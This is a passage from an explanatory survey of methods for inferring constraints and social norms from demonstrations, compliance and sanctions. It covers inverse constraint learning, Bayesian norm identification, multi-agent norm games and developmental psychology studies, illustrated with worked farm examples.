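2. Update each type's preferences to fit the demonstrations that probably belong to it.
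3. Add a shared constraint if this makes the whole set of demonstrations sufficiently more probable.

The method was tested on a 6 by 6 grid with ten routes from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. It correctly marked the water, which neither expert could enter, as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither had visited. Both experts travelled from the same corner to the opposite one, so their routes covered similar ground despite their different preferences.

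### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's body

A constraint learned from many tasks may still not suit an agent that moves differently from the demonstrator. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that inverse constraint learning (ICL) recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those in which it has already happened. Whether failure is inevitable from a state depends on how the demonstrator moves.

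Suppose the only real rule is to keep carts out of a ditch. A cart travelling at 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 4 metres to stop. The learner will therefore infer that a cart at that speed must not be within 4 metres of the ditch. A cart with brakes half as strong needs 8 metres, so it could obey the learned constraint and still end up in the ditch. A cart with brakes twice as strong needs only 2 metres, so the constraint would keep it off ground it could safely use.

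Despite this, Anwar and colleagues successfully transferred a constraint from Ant to other robots, perhaps because it was a fixed line that slow-moving robots could approach closely. For larger changes in body, an agent would do better to learn the failure itself (the cart in the ditch) and work out its own safe distance.

Some constraints come only from the demonstrator's body. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot infers a partner's physical limits, such as a restricted joint, so it can help the partner carry things in new tasks. These limits stay the same when the task and the helper change, just as a prohibition would. The helper should work around them, but it has no reason to adopt them itself. The grid world's water raises the same problem, since the experts there were unable to enter it. Varying the task shows which restrictions persist for a demonstrator, but not whether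 the demonstrator is forbidden to break them or unable to.

### Ground that nobody has visited

The methods differ most in how they treat acts that no demonstrator has taken and that would not have helped in any task so far. On the farm, travelling along the riverbank is one such act. A new job might start beside the river, making the riverbank the shortest way to the barn.

If their assumptions about the demonstrators hold, Chou and colleagues can prove that certain acts are forbidden. Lindner and colleagues can prove that certain acts are safe. Neither method can show whether walking along the riverbank is forbidden or safe, so an agent that avoids only what the first method rules out would walk there, while one that does only what the second method allows might refuse the job.

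| Treatment of undecided acts | If they are harmless | If they break a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid them | The agent works less well or not at all | The agent stays safe |
| Allow them | The agent works well | The agent commits a violation |

Forbidding them is sensible when a violation would be serious and stopping is safe, as it was at the simulated junction, but it is a poor general policy because a learner with few demonstrations would refuse most new tasks. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the agents with excessive constraints committed no violations and would have ranked alongside the best method on that measure alone, but they did worse at their tasks than an agent with no constraint at all.

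The learner could find out whether the riverbank is off limits by first watching a worker who knows the rules do a job where crossing it would help. The worker would either cross the riverbank, which would show that it is allowed, or take another long detour, which would show that it is not.

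## Inferring norms from what other agents do and punish

People in the same place usually want different things but follow many of the same rules. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people use this to learn norms, treating desires as particular to each person and norms as constraints that everyone in the setting shares. An observer can therefore combine the behavior of several strangers into evidence for one norm, but not into evidence for what any one of them wants.

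This gives the farm learner another source of variation, because it can watch several workers with different jobs on the same morning instead of waiting for one worker to change jobs. Suppose five carriers on different errands all go round the neighbour's plot, although crossing it would be quicker. Suppose also that each carrier would have a 95% chance of avoiding the plot if there were a norm against crossing it, and a 30% chance of doing so for private reasons if there were not. The five detours are 0.95⁵/0.3⁵, or about 318, times as probable if there is a norm. A learner that began by giving the norm a 5% chance would now give it 94%.

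Five detours by the same carrier are much weaker evidence. If that carrier's private reason applies on every trip, the five detours together are only about 3 times as probable (0.95/0.3) with a norm as without one, so the learner's belief in the norm rises from 5% to 14%.

The carriers must have different goals, or a shared goal will look like a norm. Their private reasons for avoiding a plot must also be independent, since all five would avoid a boggy plot even without a norm.

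### How people revise their belief in a norm

Tan and Ong tested their account on 200 people in the United States, using two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, whom Bailey has not noticed, can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

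Some participants estimated the inputs to the inference, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if a norm existed but Bailey did not want to. The researchers put these estimates into several Bayesian models and compared the models' conclusions with the judgements of other participants, who said how likely the norm was after each character had acted. These participants thought the norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again if the witness objected.

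The models that included both norms and desires correlated with people's judgements at 0.94 to 0.98 in the tray story and 0.83 to 0.93 in the litter story. A model with norms alone reached only 0.38 and 0.46. A model with desires alone reached 0.94 and 0.77, so leaving out norms clearly lowered the correlation only in the litter story. Many participants were sure of the norm before anyone had acted, so the experiment tested how people revise a belief in a familiar norm more than how they learn a new one.

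Participants saw norms and desires as partly linked. They thought people were more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm of doing so. An observer may therefore mistake a person who has absorbed a norm for someone who simply enjoys complying, and only other people's behavior can show that the preference is not personal.

### Learning from sanctions

Computer scientists study the same inference in normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents subject to norms. In many such systems, a new agent can join at any time and must identify the norms for itself. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives reasons why the other agents may not simply tell it. The norms may be implicit or may change, the newcomer may not share the others' vocabulary, and some agents may mislead it.

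One approach, which Cranefield and colleagues attribute to Savarimuthu and colleagues, starts from violation signals, which are visible sanctions such as an angry gesture. The learner must be able to recognise a sanction before it knows any norms, as a traveller can recognise anger without understanding the language. It then looks for what the sanctioned episodes have in common.

To infer a prohibition, the learner looks for an act that comes before the sanctions. An obligation is harder to infer because the sanction follows an omission. Suppose a waiter shouts at three customers who ordered, ate, paid and left. Other customers did the same without being shouted at, so none of these acts explains the shouting. The learner has to compare the two groups and notice that the other customers also left a tip.

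This approach works when violations are common and other agents react to them. It fails in a community that follows its norms, because sanctions there are rare. A single sanction also leaves the norm ambiguous. If a carrier crosses the plot while whistling and the neighbour shouts, the neighbour could be objecting to the crossing or to the whistling.

### Learning from routes that nobody takes

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, work from compliance instead, with a method they first presented at a workshop in 2013. The learner needs a plan library, which lists the ways in which agents can break each task into steps. For each agent it observes, it does the following:

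1. Work out from the agent's actions which plan it is following, and so what its goal is.
2. Generate every other plan that would reach the same goal from the same starting point.
3. Mark as possibly prohibited any step or place that appears in those alternatives but not in the agent's own plan.
4. Mark everything the agent did as permitted and possibly obligatory.
5. Drop any prohibition that an agent has broken and any obligation that an agent has failed to meet.

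Agents with different goals make this faster, because each goal makes different places useful:

| Carrier's errand | Route taken | Alternatives | Prohibitions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees to barn | Path | Plot, riverbank | Plot, riverbank |
| Gate to mill | Riverbank | Plot, path | Plot |
| Barn to gate | Path | Plot | Plot |

Each norm in this method also specifies the task it applies to. Oren and Meneguzzi give the example of a ban on passing through London while travelling. On the farm, a ban attached to carrying in general would still apply when the task changes from carrying apples to carrying crates, but a ban attached to carrying apples would not.

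Like Chou and colleagues, Oren and Meneguzzi compare a demonstrator's route with the alternatives. But Chou and colleagues count only easier alternatives as evidence, while Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm counts all of them, so a long muddy lane that nobody uses looks as forbidden as the plot. They acknowledge that differences in how hard routes are to travel produce false prohibitions, and leave the problem to future work.

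False obligations appear when the learner has seen few agents, because anything they all happened to do may look compulsory. More observations won't correct the error if, for example, a village has only one road out, since everybody will keep using it. A real prohibition can also lead the learner to infer a false one. If the only ways into an orchard cross forbidden ground, no compliant agent enters the orchard, and the learner concludes that the orchard is forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this harmless because a compliant agent could not get there anyway, but it would stop being harmless if a permitted route opened.

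The basic algorithm permanently removes a prohibition after a single violation, so one carrier crossing the plot is enough to end the ban on crossing. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that counts how often agents avoided an available act and how often they did it, and keeps the prohibition if the ratio of avoidances to violations exceeds a threshold. With 38 detours and 2 crossings the ratio is 19, so a threshold of 5 would keep the ban. The same test would also support a ban on using the muddy lane if 2 carriers in 40 used it.

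### Learning from compliance and violation together

Cranefield and colleagues combine the evidence from plans with the evidence from sanctions. They compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. After every observation, they multiply the odds of the norm by

P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm).

The probability of a route depends on how often agents comply, because an agent that complies chooses only among the routes the norm permits, while an agent that ignores the norm chooses among all of them. The probability of a sanction depends on how often other agents notice a violation (99% of the time in the experiments), how often they sanction a violation they notice (99%), and the chance at each step that an agent receives a punishment unrelated to norms (1%).

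Suppose a carrier has three equally good routes, one of which crosses the plot. With these settings, each observation multiplies the odds of a ban on crossing as follows:

| Observation | If 1% of choices ignore the norm | If 30% of choices ignore the norm |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier takes a route round the plot | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| The carrier crosses and someone objects | 0.98 | 29 |
| The carrier crosses and nobody objects | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

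A single detour is weak evidence, but ten multiply the odds by about 56 in the more compliant community. The figure of 0.98 arises because, if the learner assumes that nearly everyone complies, a crossing is such strong evidence against the ban that the objection only just offsets it. The judgements in the tray story moved in the same two directions. Where people often ignore norms, a crossing is weaker evidence against the ban, so the objection outweighs it.

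Silence after a crossing is strong evidence against a ban only because these settings assume that other agents notice nearly every violation. If they noticed only half, silence by itself would halve the odds of a ban instead of dividing them by 50.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on agents travelling through a network of 35 places under seven norms. They measured precision, the share of the learner's own plans that complied with the true norms, and recall, the share of truly compliant plans that the learner was willing to use. After 20 observations, the average percentages for precision and recall were:

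| Chance that an agent ignored the norms | Bayesian method | Mining sanctions | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The other two methods scored badly because they inferred so many restrictions that hardly any acceptable plan was left. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, since the researchers wrote the true norms in its language and had to choose a threshold for the plan-recognition method. The Bayesian method's precision is also only about 60%, so an agent that used it would still break a norm in roughly two plans out of five.

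Different norms can produce the same behaviour in one setting, so observing agents there can't distinguish them. Cranefield and colleagues describe travellers who can get from *a* to *d* only through *b* or *c*. A ban on going from *a* to *b* and a duty to go from *a* to *c* produce identical journeys. If a third route opened, the ban would allow travellers to take it, but the duty would not.

The method also needs a complete list of candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate norms of any length. The grammar assigns a probability of 0.5 to there being no norm and favours short, general norms over long, specific ones. Because the learner cannot examine infinitely many norms, it searches at random. It regenerates one part of its current candidate, then decides whether to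 accept the new version based on how probable it is and how well it explains the observations.

The test used a simulated robot arm that had to clear coloured blocks from part of a table. The task did not specify where the blocks should go, but a norm required the robot to put the next block in zone 2 after putting a red block in zone 1. Square blocks could always go in zone 3. The learner saw only where the robot put the blocks. When the robot ignored the norm in up to about 25% of runs, the most probable norm the search found was the true one or an equivalent. At higher rates, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation.

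Separate searches from different starting points should eventually give the same probability for each norm. In these experiments, the standard measure of disagreement between searches rose from 1.05 to 1.24 instead of falling towards 1. The method was useful for finding a good candidate norm, but its probability estimates were therefore unreliable. The experiments also used a single task that the observer already understood, so they did not test whether the norm would carry over to another task.

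### Norms in a game with several agents

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put individual goals and shared norms into one model. They start from a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents that act at the same time, each with its own reward. They then add norms, where each norm ν is a function that maps an agent's history h to 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 otherwise.

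The result is a norm-augmented Markov game. Each agent begins with beliefs about which norms the whole group follows, and updates them as it watches. Its own reward R becomes

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h),

where P(ν) is its current belief in each norm and C(ν) is how much it minds breaking that norm. Suppose a carrier minds breaking a ban on crossing by 5 units, and crossing would save 4 steps at 1 unit each. The carrier should go round if it gives the ban more than an 80% chance of being real. R changes with the carrier's errand, whereas the norm does not.

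Oldenburg and Tan write norms as two types of rule:

- A prohibition consists of an action and a forbidden result. For example, an agent may not move to a cell if the cell contains apples and lies in someone else's territory.
- An obligation consists of a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% polluted and the agent is a cleaner, it must clean the river within 20 steps.

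Agents usually plan for reward while avoiding what they believe is prohibited. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to a second mode and treats the required result as its goal until it achieves it. For example, an agent obliged to clean a dirty river pursues that goal as it would an errand, but the obligation returns whenever the river gets dirty again, whatever the agent was doing before.

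To learn the norms, an agent asks how likely the others' actions would be if each candidate norm were the only one in force. For an action a in state s, the update is

new P(ν) ∝ π(a | s, ν) × old P(ν), with π(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; ν)).

Q is the long-run value of the action to an agent that accepts the norm. Breaking a norm lowers Q, so violations are less likely if the norm is real. The learner also assumes that the other agents already know the norms, so it doesn't have to infer what each of them believes about the rules.

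This update takes forgone reward into account. Suppose an agent can perform some act or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0. In the experiments, each norm starts with a probability of 5%, breaking a prohibition costs 1, and the learner adopts a norm at 95%. With those settings, the number of refusals it would need to see depends on how tempting the act is:

| Value of the act if there is no norm | Refusals needed to go from 5% to 95% |
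|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 |
| −3 | 194 |

The muddy lane belongs in the bottom row because carriers have their own reasons to avoid it. Seven carriers who pass up a large gain are better evidence of a norm than a hundred who avoid a nuisance.

Thresholding means adopting a norm only when its probability reaches 95%. It is simpler than weighing every possible set of norms, but an agent using it ignores a norm at 94% and follows it fully at 95%. Oldenburg and Tan also use sampling, a more exploratory rule in which the agent picks a set of norms at random, weighted by its beliefs, follows them for a while, and then picks again.

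### Which norms the newcomer learned

In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents in a simulated world with orchards, private territories and a river. Agents received a reward of 1 for each apple they ate, and apples grew back more slowly when the river was dirty. The experienced agents were a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", and the learner was also an egalitarian. The experienced agents followed five norms, which the learner had to pick out of 68 candidates in a 300-step episode. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

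The learner acquired most of the five norms within the 300 steps, including some that the other agents only occasionally had reason to follow, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river. According to Oldenburg and Tan, agents that learn norms by trial and error, without a model of rules, need millions of steps. This learner was faster partly because it began with a list of possible rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world, not only because it made better inferences.

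The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, which the learner gave an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. The duty was hard to meet because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay. Under the learner's model, an agent with such a duty would fulfil it, so the farmer's failure to pay often counted as evidence that there was no duty. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that a better learner would distinguish an agent that tries and fails from one that has no obligation. A farmer who stops eating apples to chase the cleaner is giving something up to follow the norm, even if the payment never arrives.

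The learner also adopted norms that did not exist. With five real norms, it had found 83% of them by the end of the episode, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. That is roughly four real norms and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through the episode, 47% of its adopted norms were real, so with longer observation it found more of the real norms, but a larger share of the norms it adopted were false.

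Some of the false norms described side effects of a real norm. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred a ban on moving above that level. If the cleaner left and the river became filthy, the learner would have a reason to stand still when somebody needed to clean it.

Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A duty to clean at 30% pollution largely explains why agents also clean at 40%, without a second duty. But the learner updated each candidate norm separately, as if no other norm existed, so it could not use one norm to explain away the evidence for another.

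Some norms also survived turnover in the group better than others. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one at death with a newcomer that knew no norms. A prohibition on over-harvesting apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, because every newcomer could watch five others obey it. Duties attached to roles disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from and agents often abandoned a duty halfway when they resampled which norms to follow.

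Three learners that started with no norms still converged on some. Each assumed that the others were following shared norms, inferred rules from their behaviour and tried to obey them, which gave the others evidence for the same rules. Accidental patterns of behaviour became norms this way, and many of these norms were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

### What sanctions add

None of those experiments included punishment, and the agents complied because the researchers had built in a motive to comply. Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions would provide evidence that a norm exists and give agents a reason to comply even if they place no value on the norm itself. As a contrast to their own work, they cite Vinitsky and colleagues (2023), who study agents that learn norms from public sanctions and learn to punish in line with them. Learning this way takes orders of magnitude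 more experience than inferring rules from observation.

Useless norms are a good test of what sanctions contribute, because nothing else supports them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, call a norm silly if it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a rule about what colour to wear at a funeral. They build on a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in which agents decided whether to stay in a group that might or might not enforce its important rules. Groups that also had silly rules that placed little burden on members lost fewer of them when something reduced confidence in enforcement.

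This is because silly rules give people more chances to see whether the group punishes violations. If members break an important rule in public once every 50 days, a newcomer may wait weeks to find out whether anybody reacts. If somebody also breaks a dress code every five days, the newcomer sees ten more tests of enforcement in those 50 days.

Köster and colleagues then examined whether silly rules help agents learn to punish and comply. Their agents moved around a grid eating berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries and could not easily tell which one had poisoned it.

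Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers trained separate groups under three sets of rules:

| Condition | What eating the berries did |
|---|---|
| No taboo | Nobody was marked for eating any berry |
| Important taboo | Eating the poisonous berry marked the eater |
| Important and silly taboos | Eating the poisonous berry or one particular harmless berry marked the eater |

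A marked agent appeared in a different colour to the other agents, but not to itself. An agent that punished another by hitting it with the beam lost 20 points. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents because a punishment soon after eating is much easier to connect with the berry than an illness 100 steps later. Adding the silly taboo made them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved their results in the middle of training. Both taboos require the same skills, such as noticing a marked agent and aiming at it, so the silly one gives agents extra practice.

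A learner sorting regularities might wrongly discard a norm because it serves no purpose. The taboo on the harmless berry is as pointless as keeping to the left of the farm path. But the taboo is a norm because other agents punish anyone who breaks it, while keeping left is a habit because nobody minds which side of the path the worker uses.

### Telling a sanction from a change in the task

A serious objection to treating sanctions as evidence of norms is that an agent that loses 35 points after eating a berry may conclude only that the berry is worth less than it thought. Köster and colleagues' agents needed to learn nothing more than this, and the researchers say that compliance in their model requires no concept of a rule. Eating the harmless tabooed berry earns 4 points, so it loses points on average if it is punished more than about one time in nine. If the punishers left, agents that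 had learned only that the berry was worth less would have no lasting reason to avoid it.

Watching other agents makes it easier to tell constraints from task goals. When a neighbour shouts at someone else, the learner's own reward does not change, so it cannot mistake the shout for a change in that reward. NormGym provides this kind of evidence by marking violators with a red cross.

The learner still has to work out why the other agent was in trouble. Suppose the neighbour shouts at a carrier who takes apples across the plot. The neighbour may enforce a standing ban on crossing. The neighbour may instead be the buyer of the apples, who objects to bruised fruit, in which case the penalty belongs to the apple job. Or the neighbour may dislike this particular carrier. The explanations make different predictions about who gets shouted at, for which acts, and whether the errand matters:

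| Explanation | Someone else crosses with apples | Someone else crosses with crates | The first carrier goes round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing ban | Shout | Shout | Silence |
| Penalty for the apple job | Shout | Silence | Silence |
| Personal grudge | Silence | Silence | Shout |

The crate carrier is the most useful case for telling a standing ban from a task penalty. With Cranefield and colleagues' settings, a shout at the carrier multiplies the odds of a standing ban over a task penalty by about 98. Silence divides those odds by about 50, as long as the neighbour was there to see.

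Cranefield and colleagues allow for grudges by assuming a 1% chance that a punishment is unrelated to any norm. Raising that figure to 20% would cut the weight of a single shout from 98 to about 5. They also suggest that a learner could consider who is punishing whom. The learner might give less weight to objections from an agent that keeps punishing others who are generally trustworthy.

If the neighbour says nothing to the crate carrier, crossing may be wrong only with apples, or the ban may apply only to certain people, not including the crate carrier. Some norms do depend on a person's role. In Oldenburg and Tan's world, for example, cleaners are expected to clean the river at 30% pollution, but farmers are not. The learner can separate the two explanations by watching the same two carriers after they swap loads.

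## Inferring how widely a rule applies, and acting before that is known

A rule's scope is the range of tasks, places and agents to which it applies. The neighbour's ban, for example, might cover only apples, only certain carriers or everybody. A rule may hold in one job, in a family of jobs such as everything that involves carrying, or in every job. Only a rule that holds in every job is a standing constraint in the full sense. A learner can give each possible scope a probability and revise the probabilities as the tasks change.

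### Compliance in further tasks

Suppose the learner knows that a rule against crossing the plot applied to the worker in the apple job. It gives even odds to a narrow rule, which holds only in that job, and a wide rule, which holds in all jobs. The worker then does three other jobs and goes round the plot each time. A worker under the wide rule would always do this. A worker under the narrow rule would do it only by chance, with probability q in each job. The probability of the wide rule is now

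1 / (1 + q³).

| Chance of going round without a rule (q) | Probability of the wide rule after three jobs | Jobs needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 3 |

The value of q is low when crossing would save the worker a lot, so the learner learns more from jobs that tempt the worker to break the rule. A learner that can choose the jobs, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, should choose those.

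One crossing would rule out the wide rule only if the worker never forgot the rule. If the worker forgets it in 5% of jobs, a crossing divides the odds of the wide rule by 8 when q is 0.6 and by 16 when q is 0.2.

The jobs also have to differ in ways that distinguish the possible rules. Suppose the learner adds a third possibility, a rule for all carrying jobs, and starts with equal probabilities. Seeing the worker pass up tempting shortcuts on three carrying jobs, each with q at 0.2, nearly eliminates the narrow rule but leaves the carrying rule and the rule for all jobs at about 50% each. If the worker then passes up a tempting shortcut while mending a fence, the rule for all jobs rises to 83%.

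### Punished violations and the size principle

Sanctions can be evidence that a rule is narrow. Suppose there are four kinds of job on the farm, and the learner has seen the neighbour shout at three carriers for crossing, all of them carrying apples. If the ban covers only apples, every punished crossing must involve apples. If it covers all four jobs and punished crossings are spread evenly over them, the chance that all three involve apples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. A learner who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now consider the narrow one 64 times as likely as the broad one.

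This is the size principle. If a hypothesis allows for a set of possible cases, and the observed cases are random draws from that set, each case has probability 1/size, and n cases have probability

(1/size)ⁿ.

Each new case that fits the smallest hypothesis makes that hypothesis more probable relative to larger ones that also fit. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, illustrate this with eight rolls of a die that all come up 4 or lower. A ten-sided die could produce these rolls, but a four-sided die is about 1,500 times as likely to produce them.

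The formula assumes that violations come at random and independently from the true scope of the rule. On a farm that is often false:

| How the punished crossings arise | Chance that all three involve apples if the ban covers every job | Odds for the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all four jobs | 0.016 | 64 to 1 |
| 80% from the apple job, where crossing saves most | 0.51 | 2 to 1 |
| The learner watched only the apple job | 1 | Even |

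A learner trained on one task is in the bottom row. All the violations it has seen come from that task, so it can't tell from them whether the rule extends further. Concluding that the rule is narrow would be a mistake, because that treats the record as an even sample across tasks.

Applied without limit, the size principle would also prevent learning. Three punished crossings may share incidental details, such as happening on a Tuesday, in the rain, with carriers in brown coats, and the smallest rule that fits forbids only those three crossings. A learner needs some prior preference for broader rules to generalise at all.

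### How people judge scope

Partington and colleagues tested whether adults follow the size principle when they judge which groups a rule covers. The 480 participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then marked four ribbon-wearers from one group, one after another, as breaking a rule. That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the population, depending on the condition. Participants judged whether other individuals, including a visitor of a third kind, were also breaking the rule, and then repeated the task with hats.

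If all four violations come from a group that makes up 20% of the island, the size principle favours a rule for that group alone by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. At 80% the odds are only 2.4 to 1. The table compares a learner that starts from even odds with what participants did:

| Share of the island in the marked group | Model's probability that the rule covers everyone | Participants who applied it to the unmarked group | Participants who applied it to the visitor |
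|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | 72% |

In the last condition there was no second group on the island, so the "unmarked group" was new to the participants. Their judgements moved in the predicted direction, but participants favoured wide rules much more than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior expectation that rules are inclusive. But no single prior fits all the results. If we read the percentages as probabilities, the 28% requires prior odds of about 240 to 1 for a wide rule, while the 71% requires only about 2.4 to 1. Participants may have had different priors, and they may also have given the four examples less weight because they couldn't know whether the experimenters had picked them at random.

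*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023), the journal version, adds 120 children aged five to eight, who saw either the 20% or the 80% condition. The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like the adults. They applied the rule to everyone in 24% of usable trials when the violations came from the small group and in 55% when they came from the large one. The five- and six-year-olds did so in 62% and 58% respectively, so group size made little difference to their judgements. When the children put the rule into their own words, though, they stated narrow rules more often overall in the 20% condition.

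The studies varied only the group, and each participant saw examples labelled as violations. They are evidence that people can infer a rule's scope from a few examples without being told its limits, but they don't test how people generalise from one task to another.

### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

A rule's scope also depends on whose acts it covers. "Don't break your promises" covers only a person's own acts, while "keep broken promises to a minimum" also covers promises that the person could stop others from breaking. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that the size principle explains why people infer the narrower rule. One's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, and children mostly hear about violations of the narrower rule. If half the violations of the broader rule would be failures to stop someone else,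 three examples of people breaking their own promises favour the narrower rule by 8 to 1.

If the neighbour shouts at people who cross the plot but never at people who fail to stop a trespasser, the rule is probably "do not cross" rather than "keep people off the plot". This pattern gives the farm learner a reason to infer what Nozick called a side constraint.

Earlier rules affect what people expect of a new one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants who had just learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing it. Three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In a third study, participants who had seen laws that punished accidents were more likely to read a new rule as covering accidents. Such an expectation about rules in general is called an overhypothesis.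 It would let a learner that has found that most of a farm's rules are standing ones start by treating the next rule as more likely than not to be standing too.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, objects that many ordinary wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and unwashed dishes. A theory of moral learning also has to explain how people learn these wider rules. The size principle allows for them, because a single punished omission rules out the hypothesis that only acts count, provided the learner sees it.

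Agreement between communities is another kind of evidence. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people use consensus to judge whether a moral claim holds universally or only relative to some standard. In the book that May reviews, Nichols compares this to a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, hears people in films call it a summer month, and works out that the answer depends on the hemisphere.

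### Children who enforce rules in the right place

Developmental psychologists have tested how widely much younger children think a rule applies by watching when they object. In *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), an experimenter and a three-year-old first used building blocks in the ordinary way and then played a game called daxing, in which one block served as a die and the others went through holes in a wall. A puppet named Max then arrived. In half the games he announced that he would dax too, and in the other half that he would build, but he always built with the blocks. The 24 children protested significantly more when he had said he would dax. Two-year-olds showed the same pattern with simpler games, but seldom used words such as "should" or "wrong".

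Location can also determine whether a rule applies, as the announcement did for Max. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009), familiar objects had a special function in a game at one location and their usual function at another. Three-year-olds objected to the usual act only at the game's location. Two-year-olds did not reliably make the distinction.

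Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, asked whether children limit all rules to their own group. The experimenter, the child and a puppet called Max wore matching bracelets and called themselves Daxos. A second puppet, Henri, had a different bracelet and a French accent, and was a Fendi. Each of 64 three-year-olds saw one of the puppets either play four games in the wrong way or destroy four things that the experimenter had made, for example by tearing up a drawing. The average number of tasks, out of four, in which a child protested was:

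| What the puppet did | Puppet from the child's group | Puppet from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Played a game wrongly | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Destroyed someone's work | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The children held only their own group to the rules of the games, but everybody to the rule against destroying things. The experimenter had introduced the games with "We do it like this!", which might have suggested that the rules were only for Daxos, and Henri's accent might have suggested that he had not understood. A follow-up with 32 children removed the phrase and the accent, and the difference remained (2.06 against 0.75).

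Schmidt and colleagues' finding is compatible with the island study, in which five- and six-year-olds extended a rule about ribbons to everyone. Those children judged two groups of strangers who shared an island and had little to mark them as distinct, whereas the children in Schmidt and colleagues' study belonged to one of the groups and heard repeatedly that Henri did not. Scope judgements seem to depend on what the learner believes about the group as well as on the violations.

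Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much protest can reveal about a child's understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the constitutive rules that define a game are not social norms, so the game studies offer limited evidence about how children learn norms. That objection is weaker for the torn drawings, and weaker still if the question is only whether children attach a rule to a context.

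Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013), in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, suggest that children may also see rules where there are none, a tendency they call "promiscuous normativity". Their example is overimitation, in which children copy steps they know are useless, apparently because they assume the steps are part of the proper way of doing things. A child who makes this mistake usually wastes only a little effort.

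How a learner describes a rule also determines where it applies. In *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) give each agent a reward that combines its individual goal with a norm shared by the group, written as a weighted sum of features. Pairs of people had to pass each other in a narrow grid, and most soon settled on who took which row. A pair could describe this habit relative to landmarks ("I go north of my goal") or to each other ("I go north of you"). Both descriptions fit every pass in the first grid, but they can imply different moves in another. People's generalisations fitted the landmark description better.

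### Exceptions and lapsed rules

People who state a rule rarely list its exceptions. May points out that parents tell children not to lie, and children learn over time that nobody punishes white lies. A run of unpunished violations with something in common is evidence for an exception. Suppose the neighbour shouts at 90% of the crossings they see, but says nothing the three times a carrier runs across to catch a loose calf. Without an exception, the probability of three silences is 1 in 1,000. If the learner could have thought of 50 equally plausible exceptions, it should divide the resulting odds by 50, which still leaves about 20 to 1 in favour of an exception for loose animals.

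A rule can also lapse, for example when the neighbour sells the plot. Suppose the neighbour watches ten crossings, shouts at the first four, and says nothing about the last six:

| Hypothesis | Probability of this sequence |
|---|---|
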